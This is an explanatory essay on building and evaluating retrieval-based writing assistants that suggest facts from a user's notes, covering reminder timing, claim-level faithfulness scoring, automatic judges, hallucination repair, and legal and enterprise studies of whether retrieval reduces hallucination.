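An assistant that works from notes has to find the relevant note while also deciding when to show it. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two tasks. Its test pairs first-person video clips with a year of invented memories, averaging 618,000 tokens, of which about 0.2% are relevant to the clip. In one example, the user walks past sparkling water in a shop the day after finishing the last bottle at home. The assistant succeeds only if it gives exactly one reminder, with the right content, during the period that people marked as suitable.

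With ordinary retrieval, the best of four models succeeded in 15.0% of clips. The researchers then gave GPT-5.3-Chat either the right memory or whatever the search found. They supplied it either only during the suitable period or throughout the clip:

| Evidence in the prompt | Only at the right time | Throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|
| The right memory | 96.0% | 38.0% |
| Search results | 15.3% | 8.0% |

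The model can write the reminder, since it succeeded 96.0% of the time when the memory appeared in the prompt exactly when a reminder was due. That setup barely tested its judgment of timing. When the right memory was always in the prompt and the model had to choose when to give the reminder, success fell to 38.0%. Poor search results reduced success even more.

Zeng and colleagues also built an assistant, MemoProAgent, that stores memories as a graph connecting events, objects and lasting facts about the user. After each search, a separate call to a language model decides whether any retrieved memory justifies interrupting the user. If none does, the model that writes reminders receives no memories. With Qwen3.8-27B, MemoProAgent raised success from 7.0% to 37.5%, and further training raised it to 42.4%. In a smaller sample, removing the separate decision lowered success from 37.3% to 24.0%.

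The difference was sharpest in 150 clips where the researchers had removed the relevant memory from the history, so the assistant should not have given a reminder. Ordinary retrieval produced one in 77.3% of these clips, and MemoProAgent in 15.3%. A search always returns its closest matches, even when none are relevant, and the model tends to give a reminder just because it has received some. For the reply to Ana, the program could likewise add a call that checks whether the notes contain something the user needs for this sentence.

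The assistant also needs a record of its own suggestions. When the researchers hid the assistant's earlier reminders from it, its success rate dropped to 8.0%, mainly because it repeated itself. If the user has just dismissed "6,500 euros", the assistant shouldn't offer it again two words later.

A suggestion is probably easier to time in an email than in a video, because a draft that reads "The budget for the workshop is" shows what the user needs at that moment. But Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with them.

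The memories in this test are synthetic and a language model judged the content, so the percentages won't carry over to real notes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review, finds the same limitation across the field, where most evidence comes from constructed samples, replayed recordings and short simulations. It argues that better predictions of when to intervene don't establish a benefit, and that researchers need to compare the effects of intervening with those of staying silent. The essay experiment by Rhodes and Maes compared people with and without suggestions and found no improvement in the finished work.

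### Presenting the suggestion

How the program shows a suggestion changes the costs in the formula. Rhodes and Maes recommend a "ramping interface", which reveals information in stages so that the user can reject a bad suggestion early. Margin Notes first decided whether to show anything. If so, it displayed a small note with circles indicating relevance, followed by the subject, date and author. Pointing at the note revealed the keywords behind the match, and clicking it opened the document.

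For the reply to Ana, the first stage could show "18 June, minutes: 6,500 euros" in grey after the cursor. Pointing at it would show "We agreed on 6,500" with the sentence before it, and clicking would open the note. The date and source come first to help the user judge the figure before accepting it. A user who sees "9 March, planning note: 4,000 euros" may remember that the group met again in June. The grey distinguishes the suggestion from the draft. Rhodes and Maes warn that users must be able to tell a suggestion from the material around it, and a user could mistake unmarked text for something they had typed.

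A later version of the Remembrance Agent kept each suggestion's line in place and showed "No suggestion" there when the score fell below a threshold. This avoids some of the distraction that Rhodes and Starner feared from lines that appear and disappear. Suggestions inside a draft can't leave a placeholder like this, which is another reason for a high threshold there.

The original should open almost instantly. Rhodes and Starner reported from early use that a delay of more than a second or two seriously discouraged people from opening documents. In the essay experiment, one writer without suggestions said that checking facts with the search engine took so much effort that he almost didn't do it. People will therefore use a link to the whole note less than one that opens at the right sentence.

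None of this shows how often people open the source of a generated sentence, or whether citing a source makes them trust the sentence more. Rhodes and Maes counted opened articles, but the Remembrance Agent showed only one line about each, so users had to open an article to read more. A user can accept a generated figure such as "6,500 euros" without opening its source. The citation may prompt them to check the figure, or it may reassure them enough that they don't.

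The difference affects the threshold. Suppose showing the date and source raises the share of wrong figures that the user catches from 80% to 95%, and checking takes 15 seconds. The average time lost to a wrong figure falls from 10 minutes to 3.25, the time saved by a right one falls to 1.75 minutes, and the threshold drops from 84% to 67%. If the citation instead makes the user less careful, so that they catch only 60% of wrong figures, the average time lost to a wrong figure rises to 19 minutes and the threshold to 91%.

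Until someone measures this for such an assistant, a developer shouldn't lower the threshold just because suggestions have citations. The program can record whether the user opened the source before accepting a figure and whether they changed the figure afterwards. A user who didn't open the source wasn't necessarily careless, because they may have remembered the June meeting as soon as they saw the date.

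## Checking suggestions and measuring error

Because users sometimes accept wrong suggestions, measuring errors requires questions with known answers. About 100 questions based on the user's own notes are enough to find the weakest step but too few to detect small improvements.

### Writing the test questions

Old sent mail is a good source of test cases. The tester picks a message in which the user stated a fact from the notes, deletes everything from that fact onwards, and keeps the fact as the right answer. The assistant then tries to complete the message. The test must hide the original message and all notes written after it from the search, or the assistant may copy the answer from the mail.

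| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One note has the answer | 40 | The booking code for Ana's hotel |
| The answer needs several notes | 20 | The budget per participant |
| An older note gives an outdated answer | 20 | The workshop budget |
| The notes don't contain the answer | 20 | The deadline for spending the budget |

The tester has to invent the questions in the last group and should search the notes by hand to confirm that the answers are missing.

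Each question also needs a list of the notes it requires and the facts a good suggestion must include. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report on a September 2025 research seminar, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues describe such lists as a compromise between human and automatic evaluation. A person decides what the answer should contain, and a language model only has to check whether each item appears in the text. The list also exposes omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent answer.

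The tester then runs each question, saves the search results and the full prompt, and records:

- whether all the needed chunks were in the search results (recall at k) and in the prompt
- whether the context was sufficient
- whether the passages support each claim
- whether each cited note supports the claim it is attached to
- whether the assistant abstained when it should have, and only then
- whether the suggestion matches the right answer

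### Scoring a suggestion claim by claim

The usual measure of faithfulness, which Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, traces to an evaluation method called RAGAs, is

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the assistant has the three notes from the earlier prompt and writes: "The budget is 6,500 euros (note 2), as we agreed in June (note 1). It covers the venue and food (note 1). Last year we had 5,000 (note 3)."

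| Claim | Do the notes support it? | Does the cited note support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The budget is 6,500 euros | Yes, note 2 | Yes |
| The group agreed on this in June | Yes, note 2 | No, note 1 is from March |
| It covers the venue and food | No | No |
| Last year's budget was 5,000 euros | No, note 3 gives 5,200 | No |

Faithfulness is 2/4, or 50%, and only one citation in four supports its claim. The two unsupported claims are of different types. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim "baseless" if the context has no evidence for it and "contradicted" if the context conflicts with it. This distinction helps with repairs because, when a claim is contradicted, the relevant passage was in the prompt and the model got it wrong.

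Splitting a suggestion into claims can introduce errors, such as turning "The budget may rise to 8,000" into "The budget is 8,000". Yu and colleagues use a language model to do the splitting without showing it the context, so the passages can't influence how it words the claims. They also check each claim twice, first against small parts of the context and then against all of it. In one of their examples, a claim about extending a free trial looked unsupported when checked against each part separately, because its evidence was spread over three sentences. "The group agreed on this in June" could also look unsupported if the checker receives the text of the minutes without their title and date.

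The outdated "4,000 euros (note 1)" still scores 100%, and leaving out a needed fact doesn't lower the score. An abstention contains no claims, so it has no score, and an assistant that writes less will usually score higher. The tester therefore also records abstentions and compares each suggestion with the right answer.

### Reading the cause from the results

For each failed question, the tester can go down this table and stop at the first row that fits.

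| What the record shows | Likely cause | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The needed text is not in the index | Extraction or updating | Extract and index the note again |
| The search misses a chunk that doesn't name its subject | Chunking | Add the title and headings, or cut elsewhere |
| The search misses a chunk that does name its subject | Retrieval | Change the query, or combine keyword and dense retrieval |
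| The search finds the chunk but the prompt lacks it | Reranking or the passage limit | Keep more passages |
| The notes lack the answer but the assistant gives one | Abstention | Add a check for sufficient context |
| The context is sufficient but the assistant shows nothing | Too much abstention | Loosen the instruction or the threshold |
| The prompt has both versions and the suggestion uses the old one | Dates | Add dates, or mark the old note as replaced |
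| The context is sufficient but a claim is unsupported or misread | Generation | Change the instructions or the model |
| The claim is supported but the citation is wrong | Citation | Check each citation before showing it |
| Every check passes but the suggestion is wrong | The notes | Correct the note |

Leung and colleagues automated part of this diagnosis with a program that works backwards through the stages. If the model had enough of the needed chunks, the program attributes the error to generation. If the reranker dropped some of them, it attributes the error to reranking. Otherwise, it checks whether the needed chunks contain the question's key concepts. If they don't, it attributes the error to chunking, and if they do, to retrieval. The program often chose a different stage than people did, so it is better to diagnose a dozen errors by hand.

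### How much 100 questions can show

Suppose the assistant gets 12 of the 100 questions wrong. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.12, n = 100 and z = 1.96, this gives (0.139 ± 0.067) / 1.038, or about 7% to 20%. The interval is much wider for a single group, such as the 20 questions without an answer, where three errors give 5% to 36%.

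If a change to the program reduces the errors from 12 to 8, the improvement may be due to chance. Because both versions answered the same questions, the better comparison is McNemar's exact test, which considers only the questions whose result changed. Suppose the change fixed six questions and broke two. If it had no real effect, each of these eight results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

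2 · (1 + 8 + 28) / 2⁸ = 0.29

Even if the change fixed four questions and broke none, the probability would be 2/2⁴, or 12.5%. For the probability to fall below the usual 5%, the change would have to fix six of the 12 errors and add none. A test would need roughly 400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that fixes 6% of them and breaks 2%.

Bigger changes at a single step are easier to detect. If a new search method finds all the needed notes for 18 more questions but loses some for three others, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 600 times. It therefore makes sense to judge a change to the search by what it retrieves, and to use the final error count mainly to check that nothing has become much worse.

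The same question can produce a different suggestion on each run, so the tester should run the unchanged program twice to see how many results change by themselves. The tester should also set some questions aside until the end, because repeated adjustments can fit the program to the test. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of questions. If only 5% of everyday suggestions involve an outdated note, a test in which 20% do will overstate that problem.

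### Automatic checkers

A person can check 100 suggestions, but checking every suggestion before the user sees it requires a program. One option is an entailment model, often a small one, which estimates whether a claim follows from a passage. A developer can instead give the passage and claim to a general language model and ask it whether the claim follows. A model used this way is called a "judge".

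LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* compares checkers on 11 sets of claims with known labels. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. In *GauntletScore* (November 2026), Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.5% for a system they sell, which combines three commercial models. The difference between its score and the best single model's was far too small to be meaningful. Leading systems scored 87 to 91% on RAGTruth, a collection of answers models wrote from supplied texts, but only 59 to 61% on questions written by experts.

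An accuracy of 80% is less useful than it sounds when most claims are fine. On average, Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Of 1,000 claims with 100 unsupported, it would catch 77 and wrongly flag 163. About two thirds of its flags would be false alarms, and the measured rate of unsupported claims would be 24% instead of 10%. A tester who knows both rates can correct for this:

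true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.240 − 0.181) / (0.772 − 0.181) = 0.10

These rates vary so much between datasets that the tester has to estimate them by labelling a sample of claims from their own notes.

Simpler checks have clear limits. A program can require every name, date and number in a suggestion to appear in a retrieved passage. This check would catch an invented 5,000 but not the outdated 4,000, and it would reject a correct figure per participant that the model had calculated. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version. Comparing embeddings is worse. Shen measured how closely answers resembled the retrieved passages and found that for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers scored higher on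 average than sound ones. One of GPT-4's hallucinated answers got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages.

Entailment models can have trouble with paraphrase. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) combined a small entailment model's outputs in a graph that links claims to evidence. On answers from RAGTruth, this method found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on a set of summaries, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones because they reworded their sources. Such a checker might reject "The budget is 6,500 euros" when the note contains only "We agreed on 6,500".

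Giving a judge the source texts improves its accuracy more than using a more expensive model. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Their balanced accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact claims was 57 to 59% without the source texts and 78 to 80% with them. Without the sources, an unnecessary abstention can look like appropriate caution. In one case, an assistant replied that its passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price range. A judge given only the reply found no error in three attempts, but it flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

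Numbering the source sentences in the prompt and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, and the judge still caught almost as many errors. Giving the judge a correct answer for comparison helped on questions with only one right answer. But on news summaries it lowered balanced accuracy from 77% to 62%, because the judge also flagged accurate sentences that the reference summary left out. The tester should therefore show the judge the right budget, but not a reference summary of a whole meeting.

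People also make mistakes on this task. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that after training, single annotators were right about 77% of the time, and 89% when two agreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 74.9% as a judge. It did worse on contexts longer than 5,000 characters, and ten typical chunks exceed that length. Newer judges may be better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 Flash, agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95% of 101 claims. However, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that another annotator had accepted.

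### One repair, three judges

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (August 2026), Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat tested what a program can do after it detects an unsupported claim. They split 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged into 7,926 claims. A language model then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and any claim below 50% went to repair.

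They compared three ways the program could repair a claim: deleting it, replacing it with a passage from the source, or having a model rewrite it. If a rewrite failed a second check, the program tried a source passage, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. Three language models then judged the results, counting an answer as hallucinatory if they found at least one unsupported part. The last three columns give the fall in the share of such answers, in percentage points.

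| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

The same rewritten answers show an improvement of 28, 21 or 1.5 points, depending on which model judges them. Gemma flagged nearly everything, including 97.7% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean, so its count could not fall much. Qwen flagged 74.4% of the clean answers and Llama 78.4%. *LEMON* (2026), which also used Qwen-2.5-32B to label such answers, found that Qwen's main fault was flagging too much.

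Even the 28-point drop in Qwen's flag rate is hard to interpret. Before repair, Qwen flagged 93.6% of all answers. If the repairs had only made every faulty answer as good as the ones marked clean, the rate should have fallen to about 74%, a drop of 19 points. The larger drop suggests either that the repairs removed errors the annotators had missed or that Qwen flags shorter answers less often. The annotators certainly missed some errors, since Yu and colleagues report that when others re-annotated 408 of RAGTruth's answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

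A published hallucination rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the system, so rates from different judges aren't comparable. Judges can also miss hallucinations. Vectara, which sells a checker, publishes a leaderboard of hallucination rates. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the leaderboard's rates for the newest models from four companies ranged from 6.5 to 19.2%. When Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's checker, it found only 27% of the hallucinated answers in one collection and 61% in another. If it misses as many on the leaderboard, the real rates are considerably higher.

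Comparisons with a single judge are more dependable. All three judges in the repair study ranked the methods in the same order, although one of the differences with Llama as judge could be due to chance. Someone testing a system on their own notes should therefore use the same judge and prompt before and after each change.

### What repair costs

Deletion gave the lowest hallucination rate under every judge, but it left only 64.3% of the text, and some of what it removed was correct. For example, the source supported only the part about prison in the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison". Replacement could go badly wrong, as when it replaced a claim about the ambiance in a restaurant description with a sentence about a "scattered and overwhelming" menu.

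The program also edited 83.5% of the answers marked clean. As in the calculation above, most claims were fine, so false alarms outnumbered real errors. Only 40% of the flagged claims that the researchers could match to the annotations overlapped a marked error. The researchers didn't measure whether readers preferred the repaired answers, so the study can't show which method is best for readers.

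Deleting a flagged detail from a one-sentence suggestion often does little harm. Removing "including catering" from "6,500 euros, including catering" leaves exactly what Ana needs. If the checker wrongly flags the figure itself, though, nothing useful remains and the assistant has to abstain. Hiding flagged figures can still be worthwhile. Under the earlier assumptions, the assistant should show a budget figure only if it is at least 84% likely to be right, so if only 60% of flagged figures are right, hiding them saves time on average. The threshold for a turn of phrase was 37%, so at the same 60% the assistant should ignore the flag and show the phrase.

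Rewriting keeps more of the text but can introduce new errors, so the program has to check the new version too. In the repair study, the model proposed 1,686 rewrites and only 913 passed. With a poor checker, repair can make the result worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to meet a list of requirements, using reports from a judge that saw only the answers. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%.

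## Does retrieval reduce hallucination? Evidence from controlled comparisons

Testing an assistant on someone's own notes shows how often it is wrong, but not how often the same model would be wrong without the notes. To compare the two, researchers ask the same questions with and without retrieved documents. Each question leads to a right answer, a false answer or no answer, so the share of false answers can fall either because the model gets more questions right or because it answers fewer of them. Retrieval can also make a model answer questions it would otherwise have declined, which adds both right and false answers.

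### Conversations about Wikipedia

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) made the first such comparison for chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They trained BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model that is tiny by current standards, on conversations in which one person could look things up in Wikipedia. One version received only the conversation so far, while others also received 5 or 25 documents retrieved from Wikipedia.

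Researchers from the same lab judged 100 replies about topics absent from the training conversations. They marked a reply as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas, and as knowledgeable if it contained some correct information, so a reply could be both.

| Version | Documents | Knowledgeable | Hallucination | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 34.1% | 68.2% | 85.5% |
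| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% | 81.4% |

RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token are two versions of the system by Lewis and colleagues. FiD-RAG processes each document separately, then combines them before generating text.

The best version removed 88% of the hallucinations. Correct information also became far more common, so the improvement didn't simply come from vaguer replies. FiD-RAG hallucinated more and gave correct information less often with 25 retrieved documents than with 5. With so few replies, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

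Although BART's original training data included Wikipedia, the version without retrieval still wrote that the footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. One retrieval version gave the right year, 1977, and another called him the current manager of Monaco. He held that job when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but had left it by the time the paper came out, and they did not mark the statement as false. An assistant that gives an outdated March budget from a user's notes makes the same kind of error.

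### Legal research tools

By 2024, LexisNexis was promising lawyers "hallucination-free" linked citations from its RAG tool, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims on three products, with GPT-4 for comparison, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025, first released in 2024).

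The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. According to the 2024 version, 80 were general research questions and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers gave GPT-4 no documents and instructed it in the prompt to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

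People with legal training scored every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Correct answers with valid sources counted as accurate, while refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. A separate rater agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

The first three columns below give the published results. GPT-4's figures come from *Trust But Verify*, an AI for Lawyers newsletter article about the study. The last column gives hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined.

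| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, but for different reasons. The rate is the product of two numbers:

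P(hallucination) = P(complete answer) × P(hallucination | complete answer)

For GPT-4 this is 0.92 × 0.47 = 0.43. If GPT-4 had given complete answers as rarely as Ask Practical Law AI did, and those answers had been wrong as often as before, its rate would have been 0.37 × 0.47 = 0.17. So fewer complete answers can explain the whole reduction for Ask Practical Law AI, from 43% to 17%. The product searches only practice guides and articles, which often don't contain the information needed to answer the question. If GPT-4 had given complete answers as often as Lexis+ AI did, it would still have hallucinated on about 38% of questions. So about 5 of the 26 percentage points between GPT-4 and Lexis+ AI come from fewer complete answers, and the other 21 come from more accurate answers.

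Comparing the Westlaw tool with GPT-4 comes closest to testing retrieval alone, because the tool appears to run on GPT-4. It hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents, but it was also accurate less often (42% compared with 49%). Magesh and colleagues conclude that when the two Thomson Reuters products did give answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

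The Westlaw tool looked worse partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to count an answer as a hallucination. If Westlaw's answers had contained errors at the same rate per word as those from Lexis+ AI, the share with at least one error would have been 1 − 0.79^(350/219), or about 31%. The observed share was 44%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI, so length explains a little under half of the difference.

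Several of the errors resemble mistakes an assistant could make with personal notes. Lexis+ AI described a rule from one California case as valid and cited the later case that had overturned it. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it gave the March budget as current and cited the June minutes that changed it. Westlaw presented a defendant's announcement as the court's position, much as an assistant might present Ana's request for more money as a decision.

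Westlaw also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the program adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw flags as no longer good law. If so, the claims most likely to be false would be the hardest to check, because they would have no citation. A notes program would have the same problem if it included outdated notes in the prompt but left them out of its citations.

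### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. In *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a company spokesperson told Law360 that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a kind of research it wasn't meant for. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. Both objections were fair, but when Thomson Reuters then provided access, the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

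Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied on behalf of Thomson Reuters that internal tests showed an accuracy of about 90% for the way customers use the tool. He suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. Such questions can explain only part of the gap between 90% and the 42% that Westlaw scored in the study, which amounts to about 85 accurate answers. Even if Westlaw had failed on all 52 questions that asked for simple facts or contained a false premise, it would have answered only 85 of the other 150 accurately, or 57%. The company may also have defined accuracy differently, but even if every incomplete answer counted as accurate, Westlaw's accuracy in the study would be 67%.

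In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis welcomed the comparison with its competitor and announced a newer version meant to fix many of the problems. It also explained that it promises hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. A citation is hallucination-free in this narrow sense if the linked document exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet this standard. Likewise, a working link under a suggestion to Ana proves only that the note exists.

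Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "errors", because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. The objection is fair, but changing the word doesn't reduce the harm to a lawyer who relies on an overruled case or a user who sends Ana an outdated budget.

### Later tests in law

The products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

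The closest thing to a retest, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covers other companies' products. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions about US law without knowing which system had written them. On the questions they answered, the three legal products scored 78 to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. But ChatGPT could search the web, so the test compared two kinds of retrieval. The legal products' private databases didn't clearly improve accuracy, but they did help with sources, where these products scored 6 points higher on average.

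These scores don't show that the whole market improved from 2024 to 2025. The questions and scoring were different, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A company is more likely to withdraw if it did badly, so the published scores probably overstate how well such products perform as a group.

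Even with retrieval, the choice of model makes a big difference to how much a system hallucinates. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compared eight systems on two collections of legal texts. The combination of BM25 and GPT-5 was the most robust, while systems built on Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, could hallucinate in nearly half of their answers.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently with newer models. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The same paper cites the 17 to 33% hallucination rate for legal tools alongside a rate of at least 58% for general chatbots, from a different study with different questions. On the 202 questions that the legal tools answered, GPT-4's rate was 43%. Using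 the other study's rate as the baseline would therefore add at least 15 percentage points to the apparent benefit of retrieval.

### A company's internal documents

Unlike Wikipedia and court decisions, service manuals and private notes are probably absent from a general model's training data. *Reducing Hallucinations in Enterprise Generative AI with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (De Jong, 2025) tested retrieval on internal documents at Canon Medical Systems Europe, which makes medical scanners. It is a student thesis about one company, and the model it tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old at the time. But the design is clear, because the same model answered every question without documents and with each of four retrieval set-ups.

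The set-ups combined chunks of about 512 or 1,024 tokens with embeddings from OpenAI or Google. A language model wrote 100 questions from chunks in the collection. A language model also rated how much of each answer was invented, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (everything). Two people rated the answers to 25 of the questions on the same scale.

| Set-up | Average rating by a model, 100 questions | Average rating by people, 25 questions | Answers that people rated free of hallucination |
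|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3.33 | 4.32 | 0 of 25 |
| 512 tokens, OpenAI | 1.67 | 1.00 | 14 of 25 |
| 512 tokens, Google | 1.47 | 0.78 | 16 of 25 |
| 1,024 tokens, OpenAI | 1.57 | 0.82 | 14 of 25 |
| 1,024 tokens, Google | 1.55 | 0.68 | 16 of 25 |

Retrieval helped in every set-up. The best set-up reduced the average rating by 84% when people did the rating and by 56% when the model did. The thesis recommends Google's embeddings with small chunks, but the differences between the four set-ups are too small to support this. With only 25 questions, each of the people's average ratings is uncertain by about a quarter of a point either way, and the chunk size that worked better with Google's embeddings differed between the people's ratings and the model's.

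The remaining errors matter more for an assistant. People found moderate or severe hallucinations in 4 to 6 of the 25 answers from each retrieval set-up, even though the documents contained the answer to every question. The test therefore doesn't show what the system would do if Ana asked about a deadline that nobody had written down.

### What retrieval should be compared with

Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no chance of scoring well, because it had to answer questions about manuals it had never processed and the rating scale had no category for "I don't know". A comparison like this mostly confirms that a model can't supply information it has never been given.

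A fairer test would include a model that may decline to answer and a model that receives the right document directly from the tester. Suppose the tester asks 100 questions, each with an answer in the user's notes. The retrieval row below uses the invented rates from earlier. The retrieved context is sufficient for 80 of the questions, and the model errs 5% of the time when it is sufficient and 40% when it isn't. The last column uses the earlier time figures, in which a right suggestion saves 2 minutes, a wrong one wastes 10, and reading any suggestion takes 0.1.

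| Condition | Right | False | No answer | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes, must answer | 1 | 99 | 0 | −998 |
| No notes, may decline | 0 | 7 | 93 | −71 |
| Retrieval, may decline | 76 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| Right notes supplied by hand | 95 | 5 | 0 | 130 |

Retrieval removes 87 of the 99 false answers given by a model that must answer, but it gives five more false answers than a model that may decline. It is still far more useful than either, because it also adds at least 75 right answers. The last row shows that a perfect search could add another 19 right answers and remove 7 more false ones.

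More generally, let s be the share of questions with sufficient context, e the error rate when the context is sufficient, g₁ the error rate when it isn't, and g₀ the error rate of a model without documents that may decline. Retrieval reduces the number of false answers only if

s · e + (1 − s) · g₁ < g₀

With s = 0.8, e = 0.05 and g₀ = 0.07, this requires g₁ to be below 15%. In the tests described earlier, the corresponding rate was roughly 7% for GPT-5 and 40% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini had declined every question without documents, so retrieval could only add to its false answers.

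The baseline in the legal study lies between the first two rows. The instructions allowed GPT-4 to decline but discouraged it from doing so, and only 8% of its answers were incomplete. If they had invited it to decline, it would probably have hallucinated less and given fewer accurate answers. Magesh and colleagues chose the instruction to make GPT-4's answers comparable with those of the legal tools, which give citations and definite statements. That is a sensible way to compare products, but it can't separate the benefit of the retrieved documents from the effect of the instruction.

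The X-ray study had a better baseline in one respect, because the model without retrieved reports still had the patient's image. Retrieval added both correct and false findings to the same generated reports, which a single accuracy score would not show.

Another baseline is for users to look the figure up themselves, which corresponds to zero in the last column of the table. An assistant that guesses the budget without the notes does worse than that, and with these invented numbers, even one with retrieval saves only 23 minutes over 100 questions.

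### When the right document is already in the prompt

If a person supplies the right passage, any remaining false claims come from the model or the passage itself. Shuster and colleagues tested this condition by giving BART the passage that the human speaker had used. They scored replies from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with that passage. On conversations about general topics, the score was 17.7 without documents, 26.0 with retrieval and 61.2 with the right passage. On conversations about films, it was 6.6, 8.2 and 8.6. Retrieval therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between no documents and the right passage for general topics, and about four fifths for films. The score somewhat understates the benefit of retrieval, because a reply based on a different but equally good passage scores low. It also doesn't measure whether the reply is true.

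The best-known hallucination rates for current models are the 6.5 to 19.2% that Hobbs and Hinson reported from Vectara's leaderboard. Those models summarise a document given in the prompt, without searching for it, so better retrieval would not reduce these rates. The rates are also poor estimates of how often a user would encounter a false claim, given the weaknesses of Vectara's checker.

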